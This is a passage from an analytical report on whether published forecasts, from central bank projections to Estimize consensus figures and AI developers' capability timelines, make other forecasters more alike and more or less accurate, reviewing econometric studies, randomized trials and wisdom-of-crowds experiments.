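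They used oil price forecasts, which a central bank's openness should not affect, to demonstrate the problem. With the earlier method, openness appeared to be related to the accuracy of these forecasts too, but with their own method the relationship disappeared. They then applied their method to 26 countries from 1998 to 2009 and still found that, for some economic variables, forecasts were closer together and the consensus forecast had smaller errors when central banks were more open. Publishing the bank's own forecasts was one of the three aspects of openness that mattered, along with having an explicit policy strategy and announcing decisions promptly.

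Their evidence on cause and effect is weaker. They tested whether openness now predicts better forecasts later, and whether better forecasts now predict openness later. In most tests, either both were true or neither was. When only one was true, it was usually that openness predicted better forecasts.

Cecchetti and Hakkio (2010), in *Inflation Targeting and Private Sector Forecasts*, asked whether inflation targets make forecasters bunch together, as Morris and Shin's model suggests they might. They used monthly forecasts for 15 economies from 1989 to 2009. Five of these economies adopted a target in that time, and Spain dropped its target shortly before joining the euro. Forecasts of the following year's inflation were significantly closer together under a target in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but significantly further apart in Norway and Spain.

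When Cecchetti and Hakkio pooled the countries, they estimated that the standard deviation of current-year inflation forecasts was 0.023 points lower under an inflation target, compared with an average of about 0.20. The estimate has a t-statistic of 3.0 with conventional standard errors, which would normally be strong evidence, but only 0.6 with more robust ones. Only six countries ever changed whether they had a target, so the 2,895 monthly observations provide much less independent evidence than they would if they were unrelated. The estimated reduction also shrinks to 0.005 points without the United Kingdom and grows to 0.058 without Norway.

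Lustenberger and Rossi (2020), in *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, are the most sceptical. They covered 73 countries from 1998 to 2014 and measured communication by counting central bankers' speeches, which rose from about 150 a year to nearly 900. More speeches were associated with larger forecast errors and more disagreement among forecasters. Openness, measured by a separate index, had limited effects that varied between countries, and publishing how policymakers voted was associated with worse interest rate forecasts. They suspect that people cannot take in so much information and that committee members contradict one another.

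The opposite explanation is that central bankers speak more when the economy is hard to forecast. Lustenberger and Rossi reply that banks schedule most speeches months in advance, so the number of speeches cannot respond to sudden events. But a financial crisis can last for years, long enough to affect both how many speeches banks schedule and the forecast errors.

The studies disagree partly because some measure the effects of projections and others the effects of speeches or inflation targets. Researchers also disagree about which economies had a target. Cecchetti and Hakkio count Germany and the euro area as never having had one, while a later study by two Bank of Canada economists dates Germany's from 1990 and the euro area's from 1999. The samples differ too. A secretive bank's first published forecast may help a lot, while a bank that already publishes a great deal may gain nothing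 from publishing more, as the diminishing effects in the 12-country study suggest. Results can also be statistically significant with one kind of standard error but not with another.

### Six kinds of projection

In the Bank of Canada study *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*, Jain and Sutherland (2020) separate the effects of different publications. They went through more than 2,400 central bank releases from 23 economies, 15 advanced and 8 emerging, between 1990 and mid-2017. For each quarter, they recorded whether each bank had published projections of inflation, national output, global output, unemployment, the output gap and its own interest rate.

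Their private forecasts come from the Consensus Economics survey, with about 17 forecasters per round for inflation and growth and 11 for interest rates. Where practical, they used the first survey after each projection, so that forecasters could have read the projection. They measured dispersion mainly by the gap between the ninth and first deciles, which ignores the most extreme forecasts at each end. They measured error as the absolute error of the mean forecast, which reflects the accuracy of the consensus, not that of a typical forecaster. They controlled for inflation targets, financial crises, near-zero interest rates and several kinds of volatility.

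The regression uses logs, so its coefficients can be converted into percentages. A coefficient of −0.20 multiplies dispersion by 0.82, a reduction of 18%. The table converts some of the main estimates, with an asterisk on those that differ from zero at the 10% significance level. The short-term rate is the interest rate on three-month government bills.

| Central bank publishes a projection of | Short-term rate in 3 months: dispersion | Short-term rate in 3 months: error | Inflation next year: dispersion | Inflation next year: error | Growth next year: dispersion | Growth next year: error |
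|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | −18%* | −24%* | −10% | −30%* | −10%* | −15% |
| Output gap | −13% | −16% | −15% | +4% | −7% | +2% |
| Unemployment | +16% | +57%* | +6% | +25% | +6% | +45%* |
| Its own interest rate | +23%* | −1% | −17% | −37% | 0% | +12% |

Inflation projections helped forecasts of interest rates the most. According to Jain and Sutherland's online appendix, the consensus forecast of the short-term rate three months ahead typically had an error of about 0.30 percentage points, and the gap between the ninth and first deciles of individual forecasts was about 0.40 points. From those starting values, an inflation projection would cut the error to 0.22 points and the gap to 0.33. The coefficients for forecasts a year ahead are almost the same, −0.29 for error and −0.19 for dispersion. Jain and Sutherland conclude that forecasters mainly use inflation projections to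 work out what the central bank will do next. For example, a bank that projects inflation above its target will probably raise rates.

This benefit is less certain for two reasons. First, central banks nearly always publish inflation and output projections together, so the regression cannot separate their effects, and the "inflation" estimates describe the pair. Second, projections usually appear in a regular report on monetary policy, for which Jain and Sutherland include a separate indicator. Its coefficient for the dispersion of short-term rate forecasts three months ahead is +0.17, which nearly cancels the −0.20 for the inflation projection. A bank that launched a report containing such a projection would therefore leave dispersion about the same. For error, the two coefficients sum to −0.18, or 16% lower, which is a smaller improvement than the projection's coefficient alone implies.

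Unemployment projections, by contrast, were associated with a 57% larger error in forecasts of the short-term rate, enough to turn a typical miss of 0.30 points into 0.46. When the projections assumed a constant interest rate, the error was more than twice as large. Jain and Sutherland suggest that forecasters disagree about how much unemployment matters to a central bank with an inflation target. That might explain greater disagreement among forecasts, but it hardly explains so much extra error, since a forecaster who is unsure how to interpret a projection can ignore it. Perhaps the banks that published unemployment projections did so in periods when interest rates were hard to predict for other reasons. If so, a similar coincidence could explain why inflation projections appeared to help, since those estimates come from the same regression.

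Interest rate projections did not reduce the dispersion or error of private forecasts by a statistically significant amount. This is surprising, because a central bank should know more about its own interest rate than about anything else it forecasts. Dispersion in short-term rate forecasts even rose by 23%, though this result is clearer for the middle half of forecasts and is not statistically significant when Jain and Sutherland use the full range or the standard deviation.

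The estimates for forecast error are too imprecise to rule out large effects. For forecasts of the short-term rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction in error of nearly 40% to an increase of about 60%. Only five central banks in the sample published interest rate projections: New Zealand's from 1997, Norway's from 2005, Sweden's from 2007, the Czech Republic's from 2008 and the Fed from 2012. These projections were associated with lower dispersion and error before 2006, when almost all the evidence comes from New Zealand, but tended to be associated with higher dispersion and error afterwards.

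Jain and Sutherland offer several explanations for the change. Interest rate projections may be harder to use in turbulent times, as Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen found with students in their laboratory economy. Forecasters may have stopped believing projections that had repeatedly been wrong. They cite Svensson, who argues that Sweden's projected path was not credible in September 2011, when market expectations were quite different. Forecasters may also have focused more on everything else the bank published on the same day.

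These results are compatible with the evidence that forecasters relied too long on the Fed's dot plot. Jain and Sutherland generally look at forecasts made soon after a release, before the projection has had much time to become outdated. Their method could therefore miss harm that builds up between releases.

### More projections, and promises about interest rates

Jain and Sutherland also replaced the separate indicators with a count of how many of the six projections a bank published. Each additional projection was associated with 4% less dispersion and a 6% smaller error in forecasts of next year's inflation. If the effect were the same for every projection, going from none to six would reduce dispersion by about 21% and cut the typical error by about 30%, from 0.53 points to 0.37. Jain and Sutherland suggest that publishing more of the projections lets forecasters see the assumptions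 behind the inflation projection and compare them with their own.

The benefit did not extend to forecasts of the short-term interest rate, where each extra projection changed the error by about zero. Separate estimates for each type of projection give a similar result. For the rate three months ahead, the coefficients on error are −0.28 for inflation projections, −0.17 for the output gap, +0.45 for unemployment and −0.01 for the interest rate. These add up to −0.01, so a bank that published all four would leave the consensus about as accurate as before.

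Projections had similar effects on private forecasts whether they assumed constant interest rates, the rates markets expected or the bank's own planned path. The results give no sign that many professional forecasters copied constant-rate projections without allowing for the bank's response, although the estimates for each group of countries are imprecise. The effects also did not clearly differ between projections produced by policymakers and those produced by staff.

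*Forward guidance* is a statement about where the central bank expects or intends to set interest rates. Jain and Sutherland divided it into three types. Qualitative guidance gives only a direction, as when the Fed said in December 2005 that some further increases were likely to be needed. Time-contingent guidance gives a date, as when the Fed said in August 2011 that rates would probably stay exceptionally low at least until mid-2013. State-contingent guidance specifies a condition, as when the Fed tied low rates to unemployment staying above 6.5% in December 2012.

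They conclude that forward guidance tends to reduce both the dispersion and the error of interest rate forecasts. The evidence for lower error is thin. Of the twelve estimates of this effect in their main results, only one is significant, at the 10% level. The evidence on dispersion is somewhat better, especially for forecasts of ten-year bond yields a year ahead, where guidance with a date reduced dispersion by 17% and guidance with a condition reduced it by 12%.

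Forward guidance did not bring forecasts of inflation and growth closer together in the same way. Jain and Sutherland explain this with an earlier study of the United States by Philippe Andrade and colleagues. When the Fed named a date, forecasters agreed almost completely that short-term rates would stay low, but they disagreed about the economy. Some took the statement as a promise of extra support and raised their growth forecasts, while others took it as a warning that the Fed expected a weak economy and lowered theirs.

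### What harmful anchoring would look like

Lower dispersion is not evidence of harm. Cecchetti and Hakkio point out that forecasts could move closer together because people overreact to the central bank or because they have learned something useful from it. But if dispersion falls and the consensus error rises, the group has lost more in private information than it gained from the published projections.

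Jain and Sutherland's main results contain 32 pairs of estimates, one for dispersion and one for error, covering four kinds of projection and eight private forecasts. No pair shows a significant fall in dispersion together with a significant rise in error. Output gap projections came closest to this pattern, with dispersion falling and error rising in five of their eight pairs, but none of those estimates is significant. Inflation projections were associated with lower dispersion and lower error in all eight pairs. When both fall, the average error of individual forecasters should fall too.

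The harmful pattern, in which forecasts are closer together but less accurate, does appear in the appendix. Where central banks assumed constant interest rates, output gap projections were associated with 19% less dispersion and a 97% larger error in forecasts of the ten-year bond yield three months ahead. But the increase in error is significant only at the 10% level, and the appendix contains so many estimates that a few such results would appear by chance. The appendix also contains the opposite pattern. Where banks used their own planned interest rate path, interest rate projections were associated with 86% more dispersion but a 29% smaller error in forecasts of the short-term rate.

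The absence of this pattern is weaker evidence against anchoring than it seems. In the earlier example of ten forecasters whose private errors have a correlation of 0.25, publication cut the consensus error from 1.3 to 0.69 when everyone gave the authority the correct weight of 0.8. If they anchor and give it a weight of 0.9, the error is 0.82. If they all copy the authority, it is 1. Dispersion and error fall in every case, so a study like Jain and Sutherland's would find a benefit even if forecasters had anchored completely. Such a study compares publication with no publication, but anchoring is a departure from the best use of what the central bank published.

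The harmful pattern would not prove anchoring either, because when errors were independent, the ten forecasters' consensus got worse even when they gave the authority's forecast the right weight.

Real forecasters are much more like the group with correlated errors than the independent one. A year ahead, the consensus forecast of the short-term rate typically missed by 0.68 points, and the gap between the first and ninth deciles of forecasts was 0.82 points. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, that gap corresponds to a variance of about 0.10. The square of the consensus error is 0.46, so the forecasters shared roughly four-fifths of their squared error. Averaging such forecasts removes little error, so little is lost if a projection makes them more alike. The projection can improve the forecasts considerably if its errors differ from theirs, but it adds almost nothing if the errors are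 the same.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Euro area inflation after the pandemic is a case in which private forecasts matched the central bank's projections. ECB staff publish projections each December, and the panel in the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters submits new forecasts in January.

| Euro area inflation, % | ECB projection, previous December | Survey average, January | Outcome |
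|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

The panel was never more than 0.4 points from the projection, but for 2022 both were more than five points too low. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February, which neither had assumed, pushed up energy and food prices. The invasion explains only part of the error, because inflation had already reached 5% in December 2021 and both the staff and the panel expected it to fall quickly.

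The panel's forecasts would have been close to the ECB's even if the panel had never seen the projection, so the similarity does not establish herding. Both groups used similar models, estimated on decades in which inflation had usually returned to normal after a rise in energy prices. Simply moving away from the ECB would not have made the panel more accurate either. The panel was slightly below the projection in all three years, which made its error larger in 2021 and 2022 and smaller in 2023. A forecaster who stayed well above the ECB in early 2022 would have been much more accurate, but one surprise is not enough to tell whether such departures usually improve forecasts.

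Repeating the cross-country regressions with data from these years would not settle the question. Inflation surged almost everywhere at once, and the time effect removes errors that all countries share. The regressions would then compare countries whose central banks published projections with countries whose central banks did not, and by 2021 few advanced economies were left in the second group.

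Using logs would also hide much of the damage from a large shared miss. If a projection halved nine forecast errors of 0.2 points but doubled a tenth from 4 points to 8, the average log error would fall by 0.55, which would appear in the regression as a 43% improvement. The mean squared error would nearly quadruple, from 1.6 to 6.4. Jain and Sutherland's data end in 2017, after a long period of mostly low inflation in the advanced economies, so their estimates are much better evidence of how projections affected forecasts in fairly ordinary years than of the risk that forecasters will all be badly wrong together.

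## What experiments find when forecasters can or cannot see other forecasts

Comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effects of a published forecast from those of the news and policies that accompanied it. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who sees other people's forecasts. Most use simple guessing tasks, but one used real forecasts of company earnings.

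### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

Estimize, founded in 2011, lets anyone forecast the quarterly earnings per share of listed companies. About a third of the users in Da and Huang's study were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in information technology. Before forecasting, users could open a page that showed the site's current consensus and every individual forecast. From the site's logs, Da and Huang could tell which users had kept that page open for more than five seconds. Their main data cover 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users on 2,147 earnings releases between March 2012 and March 2015.

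A regression of forecast errors on distances from the consensus, as described earlier, gave a slope of 0.42 for users who had not looked at the page and 0.15 for those who had. Since the slope equals 1 − h/k, users who had not looked gave their private information about 1.7 times the correct weight, and those who had looked gave it about 1.2 times. Looking therefore brought users closer to the correct weight and improved their forecasts. Their errors were about 0.7 cents a share smaller than other users' errors on the same release, or 0.3 cents smaller after allowing for lasting differences between users.

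The consensus seemed to be less accurate when users looked at other forecasts. Da and Huang estimated that its error would be 3.8 cents larger if everyone had looked than if nobody had, in a sample where the median error was 3 cents. But the difference shrinks to 0.8 cents when they measure errors relative to those of Wall Street analysts on the same release. Much of the 3.8-cent difference probably arose because users looked more often when a company's earnings were hard to forecast.

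They also split the forecasts for each release by whether the user had looked. The average forecast of the users who had not looked was more accurate in 59% of releases. This comparison favours that group, because it made nearly two-thirds of the forecasts in a typical release, and an average of more forecasts is usually more accurate. Users who chose to look may also have known the least.

Randomized trials in the second and third quarters of 2015 dealt with both problems. For randomly chosen stocks, Estimize hid the consensus and all individual forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made their own forecast. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with the one made closest in time by a user who could see everything, and kept 103 releases with at least 15 pairs each. The two groups had been similarly accurate in the past.

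Users who could see the other forecasts had errors about 0.2 cents smaller, and their forecasts were 11% less spread out. They also relied less on their private information, with a slope of 0.56 compared with 0.67 for the blind users. That slope still means they gave it more than twice the weight that would have made their own forecasts most accurate.

The blind consensus was nevertheless more accurate in 62 of the 103 releases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but a standard binomial test gives about 0.02. That is still reasonable evidence that hiding the forecasts helped, though much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

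A pilot covering 13 of these stocks also allowed a comparison of two forecasts from the same person. Estimize showed users the other forecasts as soon as they had made a blind one, then let them revise it. Half did so within ten minutes. The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But the average squared error of individual forecasts was smaller after revision for ten of the 13 stocks.

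The blind consensus beat the revised one on ten stocks and lost on two, but most of its wins were small. Nine were by half a cent or less, and the tenth, for Goldman Sachs, was by 1.3 cents. One of its losses, for the drug company Gilead, was by 2.9 cents. Absolute errors across all 13 stocks totaled $2.98 for both the blind and the revised consensus. The pilot supports the view that revising usually makes the consensus slightly worse, but not that it increases the average error.

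Estimize's blog called the blind data "unequivocally better", according to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds*. In November 2015 the site began hiding other forecasts from all users until they had made their own. The table shows how often Estimize's consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's for the same stocks before March 2015 and in the year after the switch.

| Forecasts in the consensus | Before | After |
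|---|---|---|
| Any number | 56.7% | 64.1% |
| Up to 10 | 54.9% | 64.2% |
| 11 to 30 | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| More than 30 | 62.4% | 66.7% |

This is a comparison over time, so changes in the site's users or in Wall Street's accuracy could explain part of the improvement. The gain was smaller in large groups. In the earlier example of ten forecasters and an authority, by contrast, publication did more harm as the group grew, because the authority's error stayed the same. The difference may arise because Estimize users had been looking at an average of earlier forecasts, which becomes more accurate as more people contribute.

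Blind users could still see the Wall Street consensus, and both groups relied on it to about the same extent. Da and Huang therefore measured the effect of seeing peers' forecasts when a well-known outside forecast was already available. The trials did not test what happens when forecasters cannot see an authoritative forecast.

### Following people who are no more accurate

Some Estimize users had far more influence than others. Da and Huang identified them with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A user scores highly if many others view their forecasts, especially if those viewers' own forecasts are viewed a lot. Da and Huang also tried three simpler measures: how many forecasts a user had made, how often others had viewed those forecasts, and how often later forecasts moved towards them.

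A user's past accuracy had no effect on their influence, as measured by PageRank, but others still followed influential users. Looking at the page lowered the slope by 0.21 when few influential users had already forecast, and by 0.34 when many had. When influential users' early forecasts were above the consensus, the consensus tended to rise later.

Da and Huang used share prices to find cases where the influential users were probably wrong. When influential users raised the consensus on a day when the company's shares did badly, the final consensus tended to be less accurate. When they lowered it on such a day, the final consensus tended to be more accurate. Both effects were small, a fraction of a cent, but they suggest that other users follow influential forecasts whether the information behind them is good or bad.

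### Guessing games

Laboratory studies give researchers more control over which forecasts people see. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money whenever they came within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, they saw no information about others' answers for two questions, the group's average for two, and everyone's answers for the other two.

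Students' answers moved much closer together when they could see one another's, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues describe this as undermining the wisdom of crowds. But the identity linking individual error, dispersion and consensus error implies that individual error must fall if dispersion falls and consensus error stays the same. The typical student got closer to the truth, with no clear loss of accuracy for the group.

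Their other findings are more worrying for anyone who treats a narrow range of forecasts as a sign of certainty. The true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. Students also became more confident. This was partly reasonable because their own answers had improved, but an outsider could easily have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), groups of eight to ten students saw one another's estimates and discussed them online for 90 seconds. Their individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions, while students who answered twice on their own did not improve on any. Discussion may have helped more than bare numbers because it let people judge the reasons behind an estimate. These figures describe individual accuracy,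 so they do not contradict the Estimize result.

### Who influences whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned people to decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, centralised networks, where one person had much more influence than the rest, or a control group that saw no one else's answers. Group estimates reliably improved in the decentralised networks. They were more likely to get worse in the centralised networks, because the result depended heavily on the central person.

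Sharing estimates can improve the average of a group of equals, even without new information, when people with better estimates revise theirs less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 170, for an average of 120. If all three move halfway towards 120, they end up at 105, 110 and 145, and the average is still 120. If the person who guessed 100 doesn't move but the others do, the average falls to about 117.

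Gürçay and colleagues propose a model in which people's confidence determines how far they move toward the group's median. If someone in a group of ten believes she is more accurate than six of the members, she gives her own estimate a weight of 0.6 and the median a weight of 0.4. This weighting improves the average only if confident people tend to be right, and Gürçay and colleagues cite studies that found a weak link between confidence and accuracy.

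A simple formula from Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, shows what a central person does to the group:

collective estimate = ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of everyone's estimates

Here ω runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when only the central person has any influence. Suppose 50 people make independent, unbiased errors with a variance of 1. With equal influence, the group's expected squared error is 0.02. When ω is one-third, it is 0.13, more than six times as large, although everyone is equally well informed.

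Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq and colleagues argue that centralisation cannot be judged on its own. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence did better when the first estimates included a few extremely high ones. These can ruin an ordinary average, but a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them.

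An ordinary average can be very inaccurate. The Zurich students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, but the true figure was 184. Across all six questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual student's first answer only 21% of the time. A median or geometric mean limits the effect of extreme answers, so using one would deal with much of this problem without giving anybody special influence.

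### A large test with mixed results

In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019), 1,707 people recruited online gave more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no other answers, the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for multiple-choice ones. Its rank in the table is the percentage of people it beat on a typical question, among those who saw no other answers.

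| What people saw | Rank, numerical | Average relative error, numerical | Rank, multiple choice | Correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 0.17 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 59 | 71% |
| Crowd's answer so far | 63 | 0.19 | 57 | 67% |

The crowd's rank fell significantly when people saw the running consensus, but not when they saw three individual answers. Simoiu and colleagues attribute the fall to crowds that started badly. The first three people never saw anyone else's answer, so how well they did was a matter of chance. When they did badly, the crowd recovered if later people saw individual answers, but not if they saw the consensus.

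On numerical questions, though, people who saw the crowd's answer had a lower average error than those who saw nothing. Average error and rank can give different results because a few very large errors raise the average a lot but hardly affect rank. Seeing the consensus may have prevented some very large errors while making ordinary answers slightly worse. The multiple-choice results are less ambiguous. People who saw the consensus were correct five percentage points less often, which fits the theory that cascades form more easily when people cannot express small differences.

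### From guesses to long-range forecasts

A famous published forecast resembles the person at the centre of a centralised network. Everyone sees it, the forecaster may know little of what everyone else knows, and any error affects all the other forecasts at once. The main difference is that the experimenters chose the central person at random, while a central bank usually has better information than a typical outsider. The bank's influence can improve the average forecast if its information is sufficiently better, but the influential users on Estimize show that prominent forecasters are not always more accurate.

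The guessing games had answers that somebody already knew, and Estimize users learned the result within months, but people forecasting the next decade may wait years to find out whether they were right. That makes it harder for accurate forecasters to learn that they should keep their forecasts when others disagree. Errors about the distant future are also likely to share causes, such as an unexpected war or invention, which makes independent forecasts less valuable.

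The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether published forecasts discourage research, because participants in the guessing games had to answer from memory or discussion. Estimize users could do research, but Da and Huang did not measure how much they did. Users who reached a blind page, which hid the other forecasts, were more likely to make a forecast than those who reached a normal page.

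### Hidden periods and scores on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. When a question opens, it hides this *community prediction* for a while so that the first few forecasts do not influence later ones too much. Simoiu and colleagues' results on bad starts suggest this is sensible. Metaculus has also used longer hidden periods in a tournament to help identify and reward exceptional forecasters.

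Once Metaculus shows the median forecast, users can easily score well on accuracy by copying it, so the site reports a peer score as well as an absolute one. To calculate the peer score for a forecast that stands for the whole life of a question, the site takes 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the user gave to the actual outcome and subtracts the average of the same figure for the other users. Users who all give the same forecast each get a peer score of zero.

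This reduces the reward for copying but does not remove it. In an example on the site, Alex gives an event a probability of 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so Bailey's forecast is the median. The question runs for five days, but all three forecasts are active on only two. On each of those two days, Bailey earns 8 points if the event happens and, by the same formula, zero if it doesn't. Someone who had copied the median on those days could therefore gain points but not lose any.

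Copying the median scores well here because logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the median avoids the errors of the most extreme forecasts. Scoring each forecast against the community prediction would solve this, since an exact copy would always score zero and users would gain only by improving on the number they had seen. Ranking users by that score could still tempt some to exaggerate, as in any contest with a prize for finishing first.

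There is little sign that most users of the site copy other forecasts. In an informal analysis of 626 resolved yes-or-no questions, the middle half of forecasts spanned about 19 percentage points when two people had answered and 21 points when 32 had. If most latecomers had copied the median, this range should have narrowed. But in a follow-up, users chose the exact median more often than a liking for round numbers would explain.

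This analysis can detect herding that gets stronger as forecasts accumulate, but not a constant influence on everyone. It also cannot detect the influence of a forecast from outside the site that users may have read before the question opened.

### AI models that read other forecasts

Researchers can ask an AI model the same question with and without another forecast, and the model won't remember its first attempt. In a 2024 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long since superseded, the median forecast of a human crowd. The models became more accurate, but averaging the human median with their original forecasts was more accurate still, so the models had not made the best use of the human forecast.

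In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AI models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of the same model. Each model first made a forecast alone, then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them before making another. In some groups all three models had the same background information, and in others each had a different part of it.

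The table shows the log loss of the group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.69.

| Group | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Same model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
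| Same model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 0.02 in both cases, roughly the same as raising the probability given to the right answer from 60% to 61%. Only one of the improvements is statistically significant, and it would not be under the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that allows for four tests. Groups of identical models also had a second attempt and did not improve, so extra thinking alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

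The pattern fits what theory predicts for correlated errors. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so reading its own reasoning three times does little to help a model correct them. Reasoning from different models can help more. Schneider and Schramm could not test whether pooling facts helps, because the background information they supplied did not make even the first forecasts significantly more accurate.

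### Asking twice

Seeing other forecasts usually helps individual forecasters, but the average is often more accurate when forecasters haven't seen them. A platform can get both benefits by collecting blind forecasts, then letting forecasters see the others and revise, and keeping both versions. In the Estimize pilot, users would have done best to rely on their own revised forecasts, while the site would usually have done slightly better to average the blind ones.

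The Delphi method, developed in the mid-20th century, already follows most of these steps. Participants give anonymous estimates, a moderator shares the results and sometimes the reasons, and everyone revises, often several times. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups usually did better than both independent groups and ordinary discussion groups. But the method traditionally aims for consensus, and anyone who keeps only the last round of estimates can't tell how much of the agreement existed at the start.

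Whether to average the blind forecasts or the revised ones depends on what the forecasters saw in between. If they saw only the average of their own blind forecasts, the group received no new information, and the blind average is a sensible default. If they saw new arguments or an authority's forecast, the revised forecasts contain information the blind ones lack. A user who has the blind forecasts and the authority's forecast separately can weight each appropriately without having to estimate how far the forecasters moved.

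Forecasters may put little effort into a blind forecast if only the final one affects their score, so a platform should score both. News that arrives between the two forecasts may also cause a revision. In the second Estimize trial, revisions came two days after the blind forecasts on average, so Da and Huang relied on the pilot to compare blind and revised forecasts.

Forecasters can't give a blind first answer if they have all already read the famous forecast. Asking them to ignore it may not work, since Tversky and Kahneman's participants moved their estimates towards a number they had just watched a wheel produce. The survey therefore has to come before the forecast. For example, a panel could answer the day before a central bank published its projection and again the day after. The first answers would record what the panel's members thought on their own, and the second would show how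 far they moved.

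## What AI developers have forecast and how accurate they have been

How far a forecaster should adjust towards a published forecast depends on how accurate its source is. Researchers can compare decades of central bank forecasts with outcomes, but AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have a much shorter record. Most of the *timelines* discussed here (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability) are less than two years old, and the most important dates they predict are still in the future.

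### The dated statements

Anthropic has given dates for the arrival of advanced AI in two documents about US policy. In March 2025, it told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person would, work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative AI systems to have arrived".

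In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small" scientific discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an October 2025 livestream that the company was aiming to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A goal is partly a statement of intent, like a central bank's projection of its own interest rate, and a company may choose one that it has less than an even chance of meeting.

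Other dates come from executives' remarks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talked about how soon AI would write most code at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He talked about software engineering as a whole at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg sees a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", presumably a lower bar, will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

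| Date | Speaker | Kind | Capability and date | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Company forecast | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Remark | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Late |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Remark | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | Not reached on Anthropic's mid-2026 figures |
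| October 2025 | OpenAI | Goal | Research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Goal | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Company forecast | Very small discoveries in 2026 | Exceeded |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Company forecast | More significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond | Reached early, in mathematics |
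| January 2026 | Amodei | Remark | AI may do most or all software engineering, start to finish, in six to 12 months | Open until January 2027 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Company forecast | Transformative AI has arrived by 2028 | Open |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Remark | AGI in two to three years | Open |
| November 2026 | Legg | Remark | 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 | Open |

Legg's statement is the only one in the table with a numerical probability. The others use words such as "could" and "may", which people often drop when they repeat the forecasts. Anthropic said in its submission that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026, but its web page summarising the submission said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, Anthropic also gave a later date more firmly, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration",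 which ends in January 2029. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year, when he had said only that it might.

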